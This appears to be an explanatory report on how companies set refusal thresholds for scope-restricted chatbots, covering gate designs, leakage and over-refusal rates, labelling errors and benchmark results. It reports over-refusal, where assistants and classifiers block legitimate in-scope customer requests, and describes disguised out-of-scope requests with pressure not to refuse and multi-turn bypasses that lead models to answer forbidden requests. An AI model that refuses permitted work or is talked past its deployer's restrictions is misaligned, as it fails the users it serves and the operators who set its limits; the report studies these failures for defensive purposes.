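# Setting refusal thresholds for purpose-restricted language model assistants

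## Restricted assistants and the choice to answer or refuse

A purpose-restricted assistant is a chatbot that a company builds on a general language model and confines to one job, such as explaining broadband bills. The model has learned from a very large body of text and can write poems or debug code about as readily as it can explain a late-payment fee, so the system needs a way to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. The assistant's *scope* is the set of requests the company wants it to answer.

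Without restrictions, a general model mostly answers whatever it is asked. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that training a model to avoid toxic content does not stop it from answering irrelevant questions, and they mention shopping bots that give coding advice. In *Keeping Assistants in a Box*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a public business assistant meant to answer only from uploaded documents. It tended to answer "What is 2 plus 2?", which the developer could accept, but it also tended to fulfil requests to rewrite an essay. Careful instructions helped, but editing another part of them changed the behaviour again.

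Some out-of-scope answers are only a minor flaw. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request, but they also worry about a bot that drifts into medical or legal advice its owner never meant to offer. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, use the term "operational safety" for a model's ability to refuse out-of-scope requests while staying helpful on in-scope ones. They make the stronger claim that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, which is a sign that its other guardrails may fail too. That inference seems too quick, because a model could answer every arithmetic question and still refuse every request for another customer's account data. Answering harmless out-of-scope questions is therefore fairly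 weak evidence that a model will answer harmful ones.

The following example and its figures are invented. A broadband company's billing assistant is restricted to questions about the company's own bills, and 4% of the requests it receives fall outside that scope. The company assigns a penalty of 4 to wrongly refusing a customer, 1 to answering an out-of-scope request, and 10 to giving a wrong answer to an in-scope one.

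### Where the decision can sit

The *gate* is the part of the system that decides whether to answer or refuse. Some gates give each request a *refusal score*, a number that is higher when the request is more likely to be out of scope. The company can then pick a *threshold*, and the assistant refuses any request that scores at or above it. A gate without a score has a fixed balance between refusing too much and refusing too little, which the company can change only by rewriting or retraining the gate.

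The easiest gate to set up is a *system prompt*, text that the developer places before every conversation. Yunis and colleagues used two sentences to tell the model to handle sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. Lei and colleagues wrote much fuller prompts for their 21 test agents, with a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for out-of-scope requests and worked examples. In both cases, the model reads the instructions along with the request and produces text rather than a number.

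A separate classifier can screen requests before they reach the model. Chua and colleagues trained two small classifiers for this. Each takes the developer's system prompt and the user's request, and returns the probability that the request is irrelevant to the scope set in the prompt. Since the scope is part of the input, the same classifier can serve a billing bot and a healthcare bot without retraining. The design lets the developer set the threshold for refusing a request, or for passing it to someone else, according to how much risk is acceptable in the application.

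The classifier may also be a second language model acting as judge, and the form of its reply affects how a developer can set a threshold. The example gate in OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) replies "allowed" or "not_allowed" for an assistant that may discuss only cats and dogs. In a self-check from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, the judge answers yes or no to whether a request would lead a model to break moderation policies. These one-word replies don't include a score to threshold. But a language model computes probabilities for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) before it outputs one, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and a system that derives a confidence score from the probability of the first token. Administrators can then choose high, medium or low sensitivity. A developer can often get a score from a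 yes-or-no judge in this way, if the token probabilities are accessible.

A *probe* uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while they process a request. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations across the request, scaled the averages to a common length, joined them together and trained a small two-layer network on the result to accept or reject requests. They left the language model itself unchanged. A network like this ordinarily computes a score and compares it with a threshold, which can be adjusted. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually cannot see the activations, so it cannot use this method.

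The last method, fine-tuning, builds the restriction into the model's weights. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model on examples that refuse every out-of-scope request. Yunis and colleagues also adapted a method called Circuit Breakers, which shifts the model's internal representation of out-of-scope requests so far from the original that the model stops producing a usable answer. Neither method directly produces a score, but a developer could get one by, for example, sampling the reply ten times and counting refusals, which would take ten times the compute. Developers can also combine these gates, and Yunis and colleagues kept the system prompt in place under every other method. How well each gate performs varies considerably between models.

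### OpenAI's off-topic check

OpenAI distributes a package of ready-made checks for developers, including one for scope. According to OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer chooses a model as judge, describes the scope in ordinary words and sets a `confidence_threshold` between 0 and 1. The sample configuration uses a threshold of 0.7 for an online shop's customer support, which covers order status, returns, shipping and product questions. The judge returns a verdict (off-topic or not) and a confidence. When triggered, the check blocks the call by default, but OpenAI's *Tripwires* shows how a developer can suppress the block and handle the case differently.

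The confidence makes sense only as the judge's confidence in its verdict, though it is easy to misread as a refusal score. In the sample output, the confidence is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.7, but the request is *not* flagged. If 0.85 were a refusal score, the assistant would have to refuse, so it must be the judge's confidence that the request is on-topic. One can get a refusal score in the sense above by keeping the confidence for flagged requests and subtracting it from 1 for the others, which turns this 0.85 into 0.15. An earlier version of OpenAI's page made this more confusing by defining "flagged" as whether the content *aligns* with the business scope, the reverse of the current definition.

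If the check applies only to requests the judge flagged, lowering the threshold to 0 makes the assistant refuse all of those requests and no others. A request that the judge wrongly passed as on-topic gets through at every setting, even if the judge's confidence was only 0.55. With a true refusal score, lowering the threshold far enough would block that request too.

According to OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide that builds an assistant for a private equity firm, a high threshold such as 0.95 blocks fewer legitimate requests but misses more bad ones, and a low threshold such as 0.5 does the opposite. At 0.7, the guide's check blocked "What's the best pizza in NYC?" and let through a question about a fund's returns. A threshold of 0.7 means "refuse when 70% sure" only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches observed frequency, so that about 80% of the requests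 scored 0.8 are out of scope. Developers have to test whether a judge's reported confidence is calibrated.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

A request is either in scope or out of scope, and the assistant either answers or refuses it, so there are four possible outcomes. Two are errors. The *leakage rate* is the share of out-of-scope requests that the assistant answers. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of in-scope requests that it refuses.

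Suppose the billing assistant receives 10,000 requests and its gate has a leakage rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 3%. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. If 4% of the requests are out of scope, that is 400 requests, and the other 9,600 are in scope.

| Invented example | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 9,312 | 288 | 9,600 |
| Out of scope | 20 | 380 | 400 |
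| Total | 9,332 | 668 | 10,000 |

The gate lets through 20 out-of-scope requests and refuses 288 proper billing questions. The over-refusal rate is the lower of the two error rates, but there are more than fourteen times as many over-refusals as leaks because in-scope requests are 24 times as common as out-of-scope ones. *Coverage*, the share of all requests that the assistant answers, is about 93%.

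The "Refused" column shows a worse result, with 288 of 668 refusals, or 43%, going to customers with in-scope requests. A test file can easily hide this. OpenAI advises developers to test with roughly equal numbers of requests that should and should not trigger a check, and the file in its guide has 12 off-topic requests out of 21. On an evenly split file, the same invented gate would refuse 95 out-of-scope requests for every 3 in-scope ones, so about 97% of its refusals would look correct. The two error rates stay the same when only the proportions of in-scope and out-of-scope requests change, which is a good reason to report them and to be wary of any figure that mixes the two groups.

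Counting also requires a rule for what qualifies as an answer, because responses sometimes open with a refusal and then supply what the user wanted, or do the reverse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified each response by what it delivered, regardless of what it announced, with a separate category for partial answers. If a billing assistant apologises for being unable to help with essays and then rewrites the user's essay, the response counts as a leak.

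### Three reasons to refuse

An assistant may refuse because a request is out of scope, because it is harmful, or because the model does not know the answer. People often run these together. At the billing assistant they look like this:

- "Write a cover letter for a job at a bakery" is out of scope. Nothing is wrong with the request, and a different assistant ought to answer it.
- "Draft a text that looks like it comes from your billing team, so I can collect card numbers" is harmful. Any assistant should refuse it, whatever its purpose.
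- "Is there an exit fee on my old 2019 tariff?" is in scope, but the model does not know the answer if the terms of that tariff are missing from its documents. An answer exists, and a member of staff could look it up.

A fourth request, "What exactly will my bill be in three years?", is in scope but unanswerable, since the company has not set those prices. A scope gate should let the last two requests through, and the model should then admit that it cannot answer them. The private equity assistant in OpenAI's guide responded in much this way when asked for the date and size of a fund's next capital call (a demand for money that investors have pledged). The question was in scope, and the assistant replied that it had no access to the fund's calendar.

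There is a case for merging the first two reasons. Hardly any company wants its assistant to answer harmful requests, so they fall outside the scope anyway, and Chua and colleagues count them as off-topic so that one classifier can catch both. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) also puts harmful and out-of-scope advice in a single risk category, but notes that they differ, since an assistant for a clinical research platform may breach professional rules by offering even a correct diagnosis. However, a gate built to measure relevance can let through harmful requests that use relevant words. The fake text message above, for example, is full of billing vocabulary. Merging also makes refusal logs confusing. In OpenAI's demonstration, the off-topic check stopped a request to explain the system prompts, although the guide labels that request as prompt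 injection (an attempt to override or extract the developer's instructions).

Merging scope with knowledge is a worse mistake. A low refusal score means that a request is probably about bills, but it doesn't indicate whether the model will get the bill right. In the invented example, a wrong answer to a customer has a penalty of 10, the highest of any error, and some of the 9,312 in-scope answers in the table may be wrong. The scope threshold cannot identify those answers, so a second score is needed to track whether an answer is correct.

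The reason an assistant gives for refusing also matters to the user. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by whether the stated rationale was lack of capacity, policy, ethics, or none. Two annotators agreed on every rationale in the validation sample, so readers can tell these apart. Across 200 harmful prompts and 16 models, most models relied mainly on ethics. The study did not cover harmless out-of-scope requests, such as asking a billing assistant for a cover letter. For these, a plain "this assistant only handles bills" fits better than a moral objection, because the user has done nothing wrong.

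### The requests behind a threshold

To choose a threshold from evidence, a company needs a *calibration set*, which is a set of requests that people have labelled as in or out of scope and that were not used to train the gate. A gate tends to perform better on requests it was trained on than on new ones, so a threshold computed from its training requests would be based on an overestimate of its performance. Despite the name, using a calibration set does not by itself make the scores calibrated in the sense above.

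Requests used to tune a threshold need labels for the decision that threshold controls. OpenAI's guide includes a program that adjusts thresholds automatically, and demonstrates it on 16 requests assembled to test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The sample entries have a jailbreak label but no off-topic label, so they gave the program no basis for adjusting the off-topic check. The program still scored that check, calculated zero precision and zero recall, and lowered its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and then to 0.85.

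A threshold computed from old requests is useful only if new ones resemble them. The usual formal condition is that the old requests and the next one to arrive are *exchangeable*. This means that every order of the requests was equally likely, so their content gives no clue to which came last. Independent draws from one unchanging stream of customers meet this condition, but it fails when someone studies the gate and words a request to slip past it.

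*Distribution shift* is a difference between the requests used for calibration and those the assistant receives in use. Zhou distinguishes two forms of drift. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, the billing assistant's company raises its prices in April, and angry questions about the increases displace routine ones. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes. If the company starts selling mobile plans and wants the assistant to handle them, "Why is my mobile bill so high?" moves from out of scope to in scope. Zhou also notes that model providers release new versions, which can change an assistant's behaviour even when the host application's code stays the same. If a gate runs on such a model, scores from before and after an update may not be comparable.

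Before launch, a company has no real requests to label. Chua and colleagues addressed this by having a language model write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, split evenly between on-topic and off-topic, but they warn that real use might differ significantly from synthetic data. A billing assistant with a threshold set using such data could face a distribution shift on its first day, and the company would have to label real requests to measure the shift.

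## What counts as out of scope

The company has to decide what counts as out of scope before anyone can label requests to the billing assistant. It measures leakage and over-refusal by comparing the gate's decisions with the labels, so mistakes in the labels affect any threshold based on those rates. If a labeller marks a proper billing question as out of scope and the assistant answers it, the answer counts as a leak. The company may then lower the threshold to stop these apparent leaks, which would make the assistant refuse more customers.

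### Three definitions of scope

The company could list the allowed topics and treat everything else as out of scope, or list the forbidden topics and treat everything else as in scope. Zhou takes roughly the first approach, defining out-of-scope advice as advice that goes beyond a feature's "declared functional scope". The difference matters most for requests nobody anticipated, which the assistant refuses if the company lists allowed topics and answers if it lists forbidden ones.

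Under a third definition, a request is out of scope if the company would want the assistant to refuse it when shown the request. This is the closest to what scope means, and both lists are attempts to write down the company's wishes in advance. But labellers have to guess what the company wants, and people inside the company may disagree.

Suppose the invented company allows "charges, payments, late fees and tariffs on our own bills" and forbids "essays, computer code, medical advice and legal advice". Here is how five awkward requests come out:

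| Request | List of allowed topics | List of forbidden topics | What the company would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a letter complaining about my March bill" | In scope by subject, unclear by task | In scope, unless the letter makes a legal claim | Depends on whom one asks |
| "Translate this bill into Polish" | In scope by subject, unclear by task | In scope | Probably in scope |
| "What is 2% of £38.50?", just after a question about a late fee | In scope if the labeller reads the earlier message | In scope | In scope |
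| "I can't pay this and I can't go on" | Partly in scope | Out of scope, if the labeller takes it as a medical matter | A careful reply and a member of staff |
| "For my billing query, write 800 words on the causes of the First World War" | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The complaint letter is hard to label because the lists describe subjects, but a request also has a task. Here the subject is a bill and the task is writing a letter. A customer service manager might welcome clearer complaints, while the legal department might not want the company's own assistant to draft a claim against it. Two conscientious employees could therefore label the same request differently.

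That choice alone can change the leakage rate a lot. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 requests, 400 are out of scope and the gate answers 20 of those, so the leakage rate is 5%. Suppose the in-scope requests include 100 complaint letters, of which the gate answers 97. If the company now rules that complaint letters are out of scope, there are 500 out-of-scope requests and 117 leaks, so the leakage rate rises to 23% even though the gate and its threshold haven't changed.

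A labeller should mark a request to translate a bill as in scope, because a customer who can't read the bill can't get much use out of an explanation in the same language. The main worry is that the assistant might mistranslate a charge, but that concerns the answer's accuracy rather than the request's scope.

The late-fee question contains no billing words, so both the labellers and the gate need the conversation to classify it. If only the labellers have it, the company will blame the gate for refusing a question that looked like unrelated arithmetic.

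The list of forbidden topics gives the distressed customer the worst result, a stock refusal when they may be in danger. The company would presumably want the assistant to respond to the distress, mention any help with payments and bring in a person. Neither "answer" nor "refuse" describes this well, so it seems better to give such requests their own label and exclude them from both error rates.

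The essay is the easiest of the five for a human labeller to classify, because mentioning a billing query doesn't change what the user wants. It may be harder for a gate to classify, particularly when users disguise their requests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

If the gate is the model itself, its training determines what happens when the company's instructions don't mention a request. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has an example close to the billing assistant. The developer's only instruction is that the model is an agent for a recipe app and provides recipes and culinary advice. When a user asks for the latest sports news, the model's approved reply is that its area is cooking, and it offers help with a recipe. According to the accompanying note, the request is off-topic and violates "the spirit of the developer's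 instructions". A plain job description therefore works as a restriction even if it forbids nothing, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the general rule that, when instructions conflict, the model should prioritise "the letter and spirit" of those from the higher authority.

The recipe example comes from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI reorganised on October 29, 2026. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the guidance is now based on five values, including "faithfulness to human intent", and OpenAI clarified how its models should "exercise judgment in unfamiliar situations". The emphasis on intent fits the recipe example, but the revision also changed some default behaviours, so a company should test how a current model handles such requests.

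Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models leans more towards answering. If the instructions of an operator (Anthropic's word for the deploying company) neither cover nor exclude a request, Claude should generally help, using judgement about what falls within the spirit of those instructions. The constitution gives the example of a user who asks a general coding question when Claude is deployed for customer service on a software product. Claude can typically answer, because the operator would probably want it to.

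Both companies use the third definition, and their examples don't really conflict, because coding is much closer to software support than sports news is to recipes. Under either approach, a model would probably do the late-fee sum and decline the history essay. The two approaches could well differ on the complaint letter, where the company's wishes are unclear and a general preference for helping might decide the answer.

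If a company leaves gaps in its prompt, part of its assistant's scope depends on a document that someone else edits, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so the October 2026 revision was at least the fifth in about fourteen months.

These rules don't affect a request that never reaches the model. The October 2025 update added examples of how a model should respond safely and empathetically to distress, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude must point people to emergency services when life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. But if a separate classifier blocks the distressed customer's message and returns a stock reply, the model can't do any of this. A company that uses such a classifier has to handle these messages there.

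### When a written restriction refuses too much

A restriction can be clear to its writer and still block requests that the company wants answered. The best measurement of this comes from access control, the software that decides who may do what with which records. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studied five public policies, each with a prose description and a set of formal rules. A policy grants a request if any one of its rules does. In some systems, a person also reads the prose and writes a list of hard denials that overrides everything else. A clause in this list is *unsound* if it denies even one request that the policy grants.

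One author wrote a clause for every sentence in the prose that read as a flat prohibition. Three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) did the same, without access to the formal rules. A program then checked each clause against every possible request, which meant 794,250 requests for the largest policy. Checking only a sample would have been much weaker, because if a clause wrongly denies 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing all of them.

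Some clauses failed because the writer had misread a permission as a restriction. For example, "The author of an item can read it" doesn't mean that nobody else can. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati counted these clauses separately. Their main result covers clauses that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, usually a sentence with "only" in it. Of the author's 23 such clauses, 16 (70%) were unsound, compared with 50%, 58% and 66% for the three models.

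One of the sentences was "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." Another rule in the same policy lets auditors read invoices. The "only" made sense within its subsection, but a clause that applies it to the whole policy denies the auditors access. About 97% of the requests that the unsound clauses wrongly denied were, like the auditors', granted by other rules. Narrowing the clauses to the organisation in the section heading would have repaired just 11 of 79, because the "only" usually applied just to its subsection, and the policies' data had no attribute that a clause could use to identify a subsection.

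Without the check, the four lists would have blocked 16% to 70% of the requests one policy allows and 55% to 78% of those another allows. These are shares of possible requests, so the effect on real traffic could be larger or smaller. With the unsound clauses removed, the lists blocked no legitimate requests.

This damage is easy to overlook if one measures only the forbidden requests that get through. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati put the author's unchecked list into a complete system, the share of forbidden requests granted under one policy fell from 30% to 8%, but the system also withheld 54% of the legitimate requests. The models also made a less noticeable error in the opposite direction, as 12 of their 113 clauses covered no request. For example, all three models wrote a clause about registered private receivers for a policy in which every private receiver was unregistered.

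The mechanism probably carries over to scope policies for assistants. Suppose the payments section of the billing assistant's prompt contains "Only discuss payment dates and methods", while a later section allows questions about router rental charges. A developer who turns the first sentence into a separate filter will block the router questions. A model that reads the whole prompt along with each request is more likely to recognize that "only" applies just to the payments section. The Claude models in the audit wrote unsound clauses even though they had read the full descriptions. But writing a rule that covers every possible request is harder than judging a single request, so this is weak evidence about a model that decides whether to allow each request.

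The percentages, however, shouldn't be applied to chatbots. Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, and each of those set rules for several organisations. A two-paragraph prompt has far fewer places where its sentences could conflict. The clauses also came from only one person, who had seen the results of the check, and three models from a single company.

A company also cannot copy the exhaustive check, because users can type anything and no formal rules define which requests an assistant should answer. It can instead test each restriction on a random sample of in-scope requests and read every one that the restriction would refuse. If a restriction refuses none of 1,000, the company can be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 0.3% of such requests, because at a rate of 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one refusal 95% of the time. This works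 only if people have correctly labelled the sample as in scope.

### How well labellers agree

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, measured agreement between annotators on a related label. They call a question out of scope if it looks relevant to a document but the document doesn't answer it. In this report's terms, that is missing knowledge, which doesn't depend on the deployer's scope. They used a language model to generate questions about news articles, some answerable from the article and some not, and had pairs of trained computer science students label 216 of them.

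Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75, 0.81 and 0.86 for the three pairs. These are good scores, but the pairs still disagreed on about one in ten questions (21 of 216, calculated from the published accuracy figures). Two more annotators settled those cases. According to the final labels, the language model had mislabelled 11 of its own questions, or 5%.

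People labelling billing requests might do better or worse than ELOQ's annotators. Their task may be harder because an ELOQ annotator can look for the answer in the article, while they have no text to check for whether the company wants its assistant to help with complaint letters. But it may also be easier, since ELOQ deliberately produces unanswerable questions that look answerable, and many of the out-of-scope requests a billing assistant receives are probably obvious.

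### What mislabelled requests do to the leakage rate

Even a small share of wrong labels can swamp a measured leakage rate, because in-scope requests are so much more common. Return to the invented 10,000 requests, with a true leakage rate of 5% and a true over-refusal rate of 3%. Suppose that labellers mark 2% of the in-scope requests as out of scope and 5% of the out-of-scope requests as in scope, and that these mistakes are unrelated to what the gate does. These rates are invented too. The requests labelled out of scope are then:

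| Labelled out of scope (invented) | Requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Truly out of scope | 380 | 19 |
| Truly in scope | 192 | 186 |
| Total | 572 | 205 |

The measured leakage rate is 205 out of 572, or 36%, about seven times the true rate. The measured over-refusal rate rises only slightly, from 3% to 3.2%.

In general, let $p$ be the share of requests that are out of scope, $L$ the true leakage rate and $R$ the true over-refusal rate. Let $a$ be the share of in-scope requests that labellers mark as out of scope, and $b$ the share of out-of-scope requests that they mark as in scope. Then

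$$\text{measured leakage} = \frac{p(1-b)L + (1-p)\,a\,(1-R)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

When $p$ is small, even a small $a$ can make the second term in the numerator dominate. If labels were wrong 5% of the time in each direction, close to the error rate of ELOQ's generated labels, the invented gate's measured leakage rate would be 56%. On a file split evenly between in-scope and out-of-scope requests, the same error rates would give 9.6%. The measured leakage rate depends on this mix only when the labels are imperfect.

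A company that trusted the 36% could do a lot of harm by trying to lower it. To get the measured rate down to 5%, the gate could answer at most 28 of the 572 requests. Even if it refused every request that was truly out of scope, it would also have to refuse about 85% of the 192 mislabelled billing questions. Since those are assumed to be ordinary billing questions, the threshold would have to be low enough to refuse about 85% of all in-scope requests.

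Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Labellers probably err most often on borderline requests, which the gate is also more likely to refuse, so the inflation is smaller. Labelling errors can also lower the measured leakage rate. If one language model both labels the requests and acts as the gate, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, if it misclassifies the 20 leaked requests as billing questions in both roles and makes no other labelling mistakes, the measured leakage rate is zero.

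Correcting the inflation takes fairly little work. A second person can relabel the 205 answered requests that were labelled out of scope, without seeing the first label or the gate's decision. If this person catches all 186 mistakes, 19 leaks remain among 386 requests, or 4.9%. Finding leaks that the first labeller also missed takes much more work, because this example has only one among more than 9,000 answered requests labelled in scope.

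A second reading doesn't help with the complaint letters, because the readers disagree about the rule. Someone at the company has to decide whether the assistant should write such letters, put the decision in the labelling instructions, and relabel the old requests it affects.

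## Over-refusal and leakage in practice

Tests of restricted assistants have produced leakage rates from 0.1% to 98%. The models differ a lot, but much of this range comes from which out-of-scope requests the testers chose. A billing assistant can easily recognize a virology exam question as out of scope, but it has more trouble with a request to compare the bill with a rival's tariff, or with an exam question disguised as a billing task.

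### OffTopicEval

In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues gave each model the prompts for their 21 agents, which include a banking helper, a travel booking bot and a medical appointment scheduler. They sent each agent three kinds of request:

- In scope: GPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions for each agent. Three annotators classified every question, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered in scope.
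- Plainly out of scope: all agents received the same 3,351 short factual questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
- Disguised: a Llama model rewrote every exam question to look like part of each agent's job, which gave 70,371 requests in English.

For example, a question about writing a mixed number as an improper fraction became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The rewriting model was also instructed to add a reason not to refuse, such as that refusals would break the audit. Lei and colleagues repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi.

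The in-scope questions are probably easier than real ones, because requiring unanimity removes borderline cases like the complaint letter. A few of the exam questions may also be mislabeled for some agents, because a small model screened each question against the prompt of only one randomly chosen agent, while all 21 agents received the question.

The benchmark's overall score is a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if either of its two inputs is low:

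$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}.$$

Here $A$ is the share of in-scope requests that the agent answers, and $R$ is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised requests. In this report's terms, $A$ is 1 minus the over-refusal rate and $R$ is 1 minus the leakage rate, if half of the out-of-scope requests are disguised. These are some of the English results, for models from 2024 and 2025:

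| Model | Over-refusal rate | Leakage rate, plain | Leakage rate, disguised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% | 89.0 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 77.1 |
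| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.5% | 74.5% | 98.4% | 23.8 |

Most of these models rarely refused in-scope questions, and the best refused nearly all the exam questions. Their results differed much more on disguised requests. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of plain requests but only 63.4% of disguised ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a far larger share of disguised requests than plain ones, possibly because the disguises contained the kind of pressure that the agents' prompts warn about.

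GPT-5 therefore has a lower leakage rate than Claude Opus 4.1 if fewer than about 9% of out-of-scope requests are disguised, and a higher one if more are. The share might well be below 9% for a billing assistant whose users mostly go off topic by accident.

The length of the system prompt also mattered. Lei and colleagues divided the prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of the plain requests with only the first part, 85% with six parts, and 71% with all eight. Its over-refusal rate rose only from 0.5% to 3.7%, but the full prompt raised Mistral Small's from 9% to 28%. A company that uses a two-sentence prompt will probably see more leakage than the table shows.

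Lei and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models more prone to leakage. Five of the seven Qwen-3 models they compared scored worse with reasoning, but the other two improved, the 30B model from 65 to 89 and the 4B model from 51 to 79. Only these two had separately released reasoning and non-reasoning versions, so how a model was trained may matter more than whether it reasons.

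The same model can give very different results in different tests. Llama 3.1 (8B) refused 25% of the plain exam questions in OffTopicEval, but 99% of MMLU questions in one role in *PVDetector* (2026), a study of attacks on purpose-specific agents. It also accepted 99.6% of the in-scope requests there. The testers told the model to start with "Yes" if it chose to respond and "No" if it chose to refuse. Having to decide first may have helped, although the roles and prompts also differed. So a company can't take its assistant's leakage rate from a published table, even if it uses one of the models listed.

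### One successful bypass and two prompt changes

Most of these tests use single requests, but a user who gets one out-of-scope answer can continue the same conversation. Lei and colleagues tested this with one human resources agent and five open models. They began with a disguised request that the model had previously answered, then made another out-of-scope request.

| Model | Plain requests refused, before → after | Disguised requests refused, before → after |
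|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 87.6% → 58.7% | 66.7% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 97.7% → 99.1% | 74.2% → 23.3% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |

All five became much worse at refusing disguised requests, but two still refused almost every plain one. The human resources agent was unusually strict to begin with, since Llama 3.3 refused only 4% of disguised requests on average across the 21 agents. A separate classifier that screens each request without seeing the conversation can't be influenced by an earlier success in this way, but it would misjudge requests that only make sense in context, like the late-fee sum.

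Lei and colleagues also tested two short texts that a developer can append to each user request. One is an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. It cut Llama 3.3's leakage on disguised requests from 96% to 15% and raised its over-refusal only from 0.4% to 1.7%. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's leakage on these requests from 63% to 6%, but raised its over-refusal from 3% to 43%. Over-refusal also rose from 26% to 63% for Gemma-3 and from 33% to 81% for Mistral Small in Hindi.

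The other text is an instruction to reduce the request to its simplest form before deciding, which removes some of the disguise. It raised over-refusal less on most of the models. GPT-5's leakage on disguised requests fell from 37% to 25% while its over-refusal rate stayed below 2%, and Flash-Lite's over-refusal rate rose to 18%, compared with 43% under the first text. Neither text is safe to add without testing it on in-scope requests, because the same wording that fixed one model made another nearly useless.

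### Forbidden requests close to the assistant's job

Exam questions poorly represent many of the requests that worry companies. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote lists of allowed and forbidden topics for eight simulated organisations, including a telecom company, a car maker and a bank. The car maker's assistant may discuss the company's own vehicles but not its competitors', and the bank's assistant may describe products but not recommend investments.

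In Compass, GPT-5 handled 99.8% of the straightforward allowed requests correctly but only 13% of the straightforward forbidden ones. For the telecom company's forbidden requests, the figure was 8%. At least three differences between the tests may help explain why the scores on forbidden requests are so far below the 98.4% in OffTopicEval. Many of the forbidden topics in Compass are close to the assistant's job. Compass ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whereas OffTopicEval used its default settings. Compass also required an explicit refusal that broke none of the organisation's rules, so some of the failures may not be leaks in the sense used here. On disguised requests, most of the closed models' failures were clearly leaks, because the replies refused and then supplied the forbidden content anyway.

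Choi and colleagues then put a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, in front of GPT-5 as a separate gate:

| Requests handled correctly | GPT-5 alone | With the separate gate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, straightforward | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Allowed, but similar to forbidden ones | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Forbidden, straightforward | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden, disguised | 3.3% | 54.2% |

The paper's text reports that the gate scores above 96% on disguised requests too, but its results table gives 54% to 61% across the five models. The second row is the most worrying. In one of these requests, someone whose colleague had collapsed with chest pain asked for the emergency cardiac unit's number and entrance. The healthcare assistant should give these contact details, but the request resembles one for a diagnosis, which it must refuse. Choi and colleagues designed such requests to be confusing, so the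 5% loss on straightforward ones is a better guide to ordinary traffic, though even 5% is a lot if nearly all requests are in scope.

More recent models still have trouble when a single request involves several rules. A customer might ask the billing assistant, "Why did I get this late fee, and can I sue you over it?" The assistant should explain the fee and decline to give legal advice. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 such requests for 30 simulated companies and listed what each response had to include and avoid. GPT-5.5 made an error on 15.9% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 27.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49.3%. When the researchers tested the rules one at a time on five of the nine models in the study, error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%.

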